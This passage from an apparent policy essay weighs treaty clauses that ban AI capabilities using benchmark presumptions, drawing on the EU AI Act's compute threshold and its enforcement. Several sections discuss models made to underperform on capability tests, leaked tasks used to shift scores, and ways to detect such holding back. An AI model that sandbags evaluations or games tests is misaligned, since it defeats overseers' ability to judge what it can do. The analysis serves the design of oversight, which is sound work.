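In the simplest combination, the main text of the treaty describes the ability and an annex lists tests. If a model reaches the score in the annex, the panel presumes that it has the ability, and the accused state must show that it doesn't. If the model scores lower, the panel presumes nothing, and the accuser must prove the case with other evidence.

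A one-way presumption is stricter because a high score proves a breach regardless of the accused state's evidence, though a low score still does not prove compliance. MIRI's rule on unauthorised training works this way.

Under a two-way presumption, a low score also creates a presumption that the model is permitted. Either side may rebut the result, but someone who accuses a low-scoring model must show what it can do and explain why the score is misleading.

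Drafters could instead keep Clause T and also ban designing a model to do worse in tests than in use, much as vehicle law sets emission limits and bans defeat devices.

| Combination | Score of 60% or more | Score below 60% | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex of tests that raise a presumption | Forbidden unless the accused state disproves the ability | Lawful unless the accuser proves the ability | The panel must weigh other evidence in many disputes |
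| One-way presumption | Forbidden | Lawful unless the accuser proves the ability | It condemns models that only memorised answers |
| Two-way presumption | Forbidden unless the accused state disproves the ability | Lawful unless the accuser proves the ability and explains the score | It rewards a developer who lowers the score without detection |
| Test limit and a ban on holding back | Forbidden | Lawful unless the developer designed the model to do worse in tests | It misses capable models that score low for innocent reasons |

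A high score should count for more than a low one because developers under a ban have a reason to lower scores and none to raise them. Suppose the panel initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. If every developer is honest, 90% of models with the ability score at least 60% on Suite S, and so do 5% of models without it, through leaks or luck. A score of 60% or more then raises the panel's estimate to 82%, and a lower score reduces it to under 3%.

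Suppose that many developers make their capable models underperform on the test, so that only half of those models reach 60%. A high score still raises the panel's belief to 71%, but a low score leaves it at about 12%. If a missed breach is ten times as bad as a false finding, the panel should act on any belief above about 9%, so a low score would no longer be enough to clear a model.

On the same invented figures, between 18% and 29% of the models that reached a high score would lack the ability, which is a reason not to treat the score as conclusive. A government that fears an irreversible disaster might accept that error rate, but a developer who could prove within a month that its model had memorised the answers would not.

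Enforcing a ban on holding back would require separate evidence. Testers could give the model a little further training on tasks like those in Suite S. If its score jumped from 58% to 85% while comparable models gained only a few points, the model probably already had the ability. If the ban depended on purpose, as the English court decided for defeat devices, the panel would also need evidence of what the developer intended. Without that condition, the ban would cover any model that underperformed because of a poor harness, and would come close to Clause A.

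### Clause C

Clause C, also invented, uses the first combination and adds the ban on holding back.

> **Clause C.**
>
> 1. Each party shall prohibit any AI model that meets the conditions in Clause A.
> 2. The panel shall presume that a model meets those conditions if it averages 60% or more, over two runs by different laboratories, on a suite listed in the Annex. The accused party may rebut the presumption with results on new tasks that the panel chooses.
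> 3. A lower score raises no presumption. The accuser may prove its case with any reliable evidence.
> 4. Each party shall prohibit developers from designing a model to do worse in tests than in use.
> 5. If the panel has reasonable grounds to suspect a model and the responsible party does not submit it within 60 days, the panel shall presume that the model meets the conditions.

When Heron scores 58% and the company's logs show 27 finished projects out of 40, no presumption arises, but the panel may consider the logs. The accuser must show that the logs are genuine and that staff didn't pick easy projects. If it does, Heron is forbidden, as under Clause A.

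When Heron scores 63% because of leaked tasks, the panel presumes a breach. The accused state then asks for new tasks, and Heron's 31% on them rebuts the presumption. The state has an incentive to make Heron fail the new tasks, so the panel would also look for signs that Heron was holding back. Heron should stay out of use until the panel decides, because otherwise the state could gain by delaying the case.

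The two laboratories' scores of 57% and 62% average 59.5%, so no presumption arises. The accuser can still ask for the trial of 20 month-long projects. If the result is inconclusive, Heron remains lawful, because the accuser must prove its case.

Paragraph 5 matters most when nobody has tested Heron. If ten engineers produce 120 months of work in six months, the panel has reasonable grounds for suspicion and asks for the model. If the state refuses, the panel presumes a breach, and the possibility that the engineers simply worked faster no longer prevents a finding. The state can escape the presumption by submitting Heron. An innocent state might refuse because it fears that the testers will steal its model, so the rule is fair only if the panel can offer a testing site that the state has reason to trust.

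### The EU's working example

The European Union's AI Act is built much like Clause C, but it imposes duties on developers instead of banning their models. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them.

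Lawmakers gave their reasons in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act. They saw compute as one of several ways to approximate what a model can do, and they recognised that people might understand its abilities better after release. They wanted officials to adjust the threshold as technology changed and to use benchmarks alongside it.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met the condition or will meet it. The Commission expects developers to estimate the compute before the main training run begins, so the duty to notify can arise before the model exists.

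The developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer, which should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission also advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected tools. Officials then decide whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and give it access to the file, subject to confidentiality.

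The developer's duties continue during this procedure. The developer can't rely on its safeguards to make its case, because the Commission treats them as managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

A model trained with less compute can still fall into the class. The Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, based on the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. Recital 111 gives examples of these criteria, including the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission may update the criteria itself. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. By MIRI's estimate of its training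 compute, DeepSeek-R1 is below the EU's compute threshold, so only a designation could put it in the class.

The guidelines also contain something close to a two-way presumption for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission looks for more than 10²³ operations of training and the ability to generate language, or to make images or video from text. However, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission chose this approach after concluding that it could not feasibly list the abilities such a model must have.

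The definition of high-impact capabilities would work badly in a ban, because the Commission regards it as a level that rises as the most advanced models improve. A ban worded this way would always forbid the best models, however harmless, and it might permit a dangerous old model once newer ones had overtaken it.

### How the EU has applied its presumption

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes that year as one of technical discussions between developers and its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information and access to models, ask for a model's withdrawal from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover. A new scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports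 the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered the safety and security of models, and the Commission did not name its recipients. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Neither set concerned whether the office had classified a model correctly, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle a contested rebuttal.

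Upkeep has gone less well. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary, through a delegated act, a technical rule that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can veto. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission noted that until it adopted such an act, only compute could trigger the presumption. The official text of July 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

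Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission already had technical advice from its own science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), which had run a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025. One of the pool's six reports concerned compute thresholds.

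Under the EU's definition, an old compute threshold covers too many models, because a model can pass 10²⁵ operations and still be far behind the most advanced ones. Under a treaty with a fixed description of ability, an old threshold would cover too few. As the compute needed for the forbidden ability fell, models well below the threshold would gain it without being presumed to have it.

### Who replaces a test, and how fast

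Clause T defines the ban by the test, so replacing the test changes what the parties agreed to forbid. Under Clause C, a new test changes only the evidence. The parties can therefore let a technical body revise the Annex, while requiring their unanimous consent for any change to the description of the ability. This division would reduce the risk of a dispute like the one over Europe's conformity factor for road emissions.

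The panel that judges disputes shouldn't also choose the tests, because its members could pick one that settles a case already before them. A separate body could write the tests, and changes to them shouldn't apply to disputes that have begun.

The voting rule determines who can block a replacement test. If every party has a veto, a state whose model is about to cross the threshold can keep an outdated test in force. If a bare majority is enough, the many states without advanced AI developers could keep lowering the threshold for the few that have them. The drafters could let a change take effect unless a third of the parties object within 60 days, and also require support from at least half of the states with leading developers. The United States and China might still each insist on a veto. If the drafters grant it, they could have new tests replace old ones automatically on a fixed date,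 so that a veto could only delay a change until then.

Tests would need quick updates, since FrontierMath's hardest problems lasted only 14 months. Changing the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention takes about a year even when no state objects, so a new AI test approved under that procedure could be nearly out of date by the time it took effect. Officials can act faster when they don't need consent. For the EU's guidelines, the Commission opened a public consultation on 22 April 2025 and published the final text on 18 July, after changing its proposed figure for general-purpose models. It could move quickly partly because the guidelines bind no developer, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority. States would want more say over a number that could get one of their models banned.

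The technical body can save time by preparing a replacement test suite while the current one still works. It can also track how often accused states rebut the presumption. If they succeed in three cases out of five, a score of 60% no longer indicates the ability, even if few models have come near 100%.

The body then has to choose a new score without appearing to favour anyone. It could run both suites on the same reference models. If the old line falls between a model that scores 57% on the old suite and 34% on the new one, and another that scores 63% and 42%, the new line belongs between 34% and 42%. This method keeps the line at the level the parties agreed, so officials have less room to choose which states' models cross it.

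Matching scores between the old and new tests fails when models have trained on the old tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score, for example, fell from 78.5% to 5.5% on the second version. An official who matched scores to preserve a 60% line would have to put the new line below 5.5%, where it might catch many harmless models. The body would have to calibrate with models trained on neither suite. If the ban is working, the body would also have no legal model above the line to test, so it would have to extrapolate.

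### Does a new test apply to older models?

This question is easier to answer under Clause C than under Clause T. Under Clause C, a model that meets the conditions of Clause A was already forbidden before the new test revealed it, so retesting it is no more retroactive than reopening a case on new evidence. Under Clause T, the same model was lawful until the parties changed the test suite.

The owner may still have built a business on an earlier result. Rules for older models usually allow for this. Developers whose general-purpose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. MIRI's proposal goes further and exempts existing models. It can do so because MIRI doesn't consider today's models dangerous in the relevant sense, but a treaty negotiated several years later might not be able to. That treaty could instead give owners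 a few months to withdraw a model, with no penalty for past use. This would help little with models the public has already downloaded, because nobody can withdraw them.

A better harness can also change the result for a model that nobody has retrained. The EU's rule on renewed notification suggests that a clearance should lapse when the facts it was based on change. The Commission also treats a model as the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main training run. In a treaty, this rule would stop a developer from escaping a finding by renaming an update, but the developer would also need to report updates that made a cleared model much stronger.

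### Secret tasks and the right to check them

Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training on them, but a government won't give up a billion-dollar model because of tasks it has never seen.

A large pool of tasks eases the conflict. Suppose the body writes 2,000 tasks and draws 200 at random for each disputed test. After the finding, it shows those 200 to the accused state's experts and never uses them again. The pool would last for ten disputes, or longer if the body kept adding to it. This works only for tests made of short tasks, because 200 month-long projects would be far too expensive to write and then discard.

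The pool also limits the damage from a leak. A model that would score 55% without any leaked tasks, and that always passes a task it has seen, would have to have seen about 11% of the pool, or about 220 tasks, to reach 60%. A dishonest developer whose model would score 65% could bring it below 60% by training it to fail about 155 leaked tasks. The body would have to guard against both kinds of leak, though in these examples lowering a score takes fewer leaked tasks than raising one.

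If the body discloses the tasks only after the test, it could also swap in harder or easier ones to get the result it wants. It can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the task file before the test. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Once the accused state has the tasks, it can recalculate the code and check that it matches. The state still has to trust that the tasks were fair, but experts from several states could review them in a closed room.

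Keeping the tasks secret is harder at the rebuttal stage, because the accused state will want to know why its model failed or passed each new task. Under the EU rules, a developer can see the Commission's file, but the Commission may protect business secrets. A treaty panel could let the accused state's experts read the tasks without copying them. Rival states would probably assume that the experts would memorize as much as they could, so the panel should not reuse any task they read.

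### Would states accept the open part?

Governments with leading AI companies may refuse any definition that goes beyond a numerical limit. They could expect rivals to use the vaguer wording against them, and a panel to interpret it in ways they never agreed to. In the missile talks, too, governments chose their wording according to whose systems were at risk.

Supporters can point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its parties have rarely had to argue about an ability. The EU's members accepted an open definition of ability itself, but unlike the United States and China, they share a court that can settle its meaning.

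Clause C gives a reluctant government some protection. Unless its model scores high or it refuses to submit the model, the accuser must prove the ability under conditions that the fuller Clause A fixes in advance. A state that still objects may be unwilling to accept any effective limit. An exact number doesn't guarantee commitment either. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*).

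### Would the score become the whole rule?

The more serious objection is that officials will rely on the score because it is easy to use, and neglect the rest of Clause C. The panel will have a small staff. Accusers won't want to bring cases they must prove from scratch, and developers will aim to score 59%. After a few years, Clause C would work like Clause T but require more paperwork.

Gupta and Reddie describe this happening to American policy. Biden's order cited the danger that AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but it set its threshold in compute, and later export rules kept compute as the main dividing line. The researchers warn that actors game a measure once it becomes a target. They also point out that Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware, so a compute limit would miss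 them. The EU's experience also fits the objection. Its lawmakers wanted benchmarks alongside the compute threshold, but the Commission had added none by mid-2026.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that a compute threshold should be a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. To make that scrutiny harder to avoid, the treaty could require the panel to examine a randomly chosen tenth of the models below the line each year, using company records and projects outside Suite S. A developer that kept a forbidden model at 59% for five years would then face about a 41% chance of an examination, and intelligence reports or a whistleblower could raise that chance. The parties would have to pay for examinations that usually found nothing, and governments tend to cut such budgets.

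Even if the panel checked only the score, Clause C would still be somewhat better than Clause T for honest developers, because they could rebut a score inflated by leaked tasks. But Clause C would be worse for the public if governments relaxed other precautions because they believed someone was still checking models that scored below the threshold.
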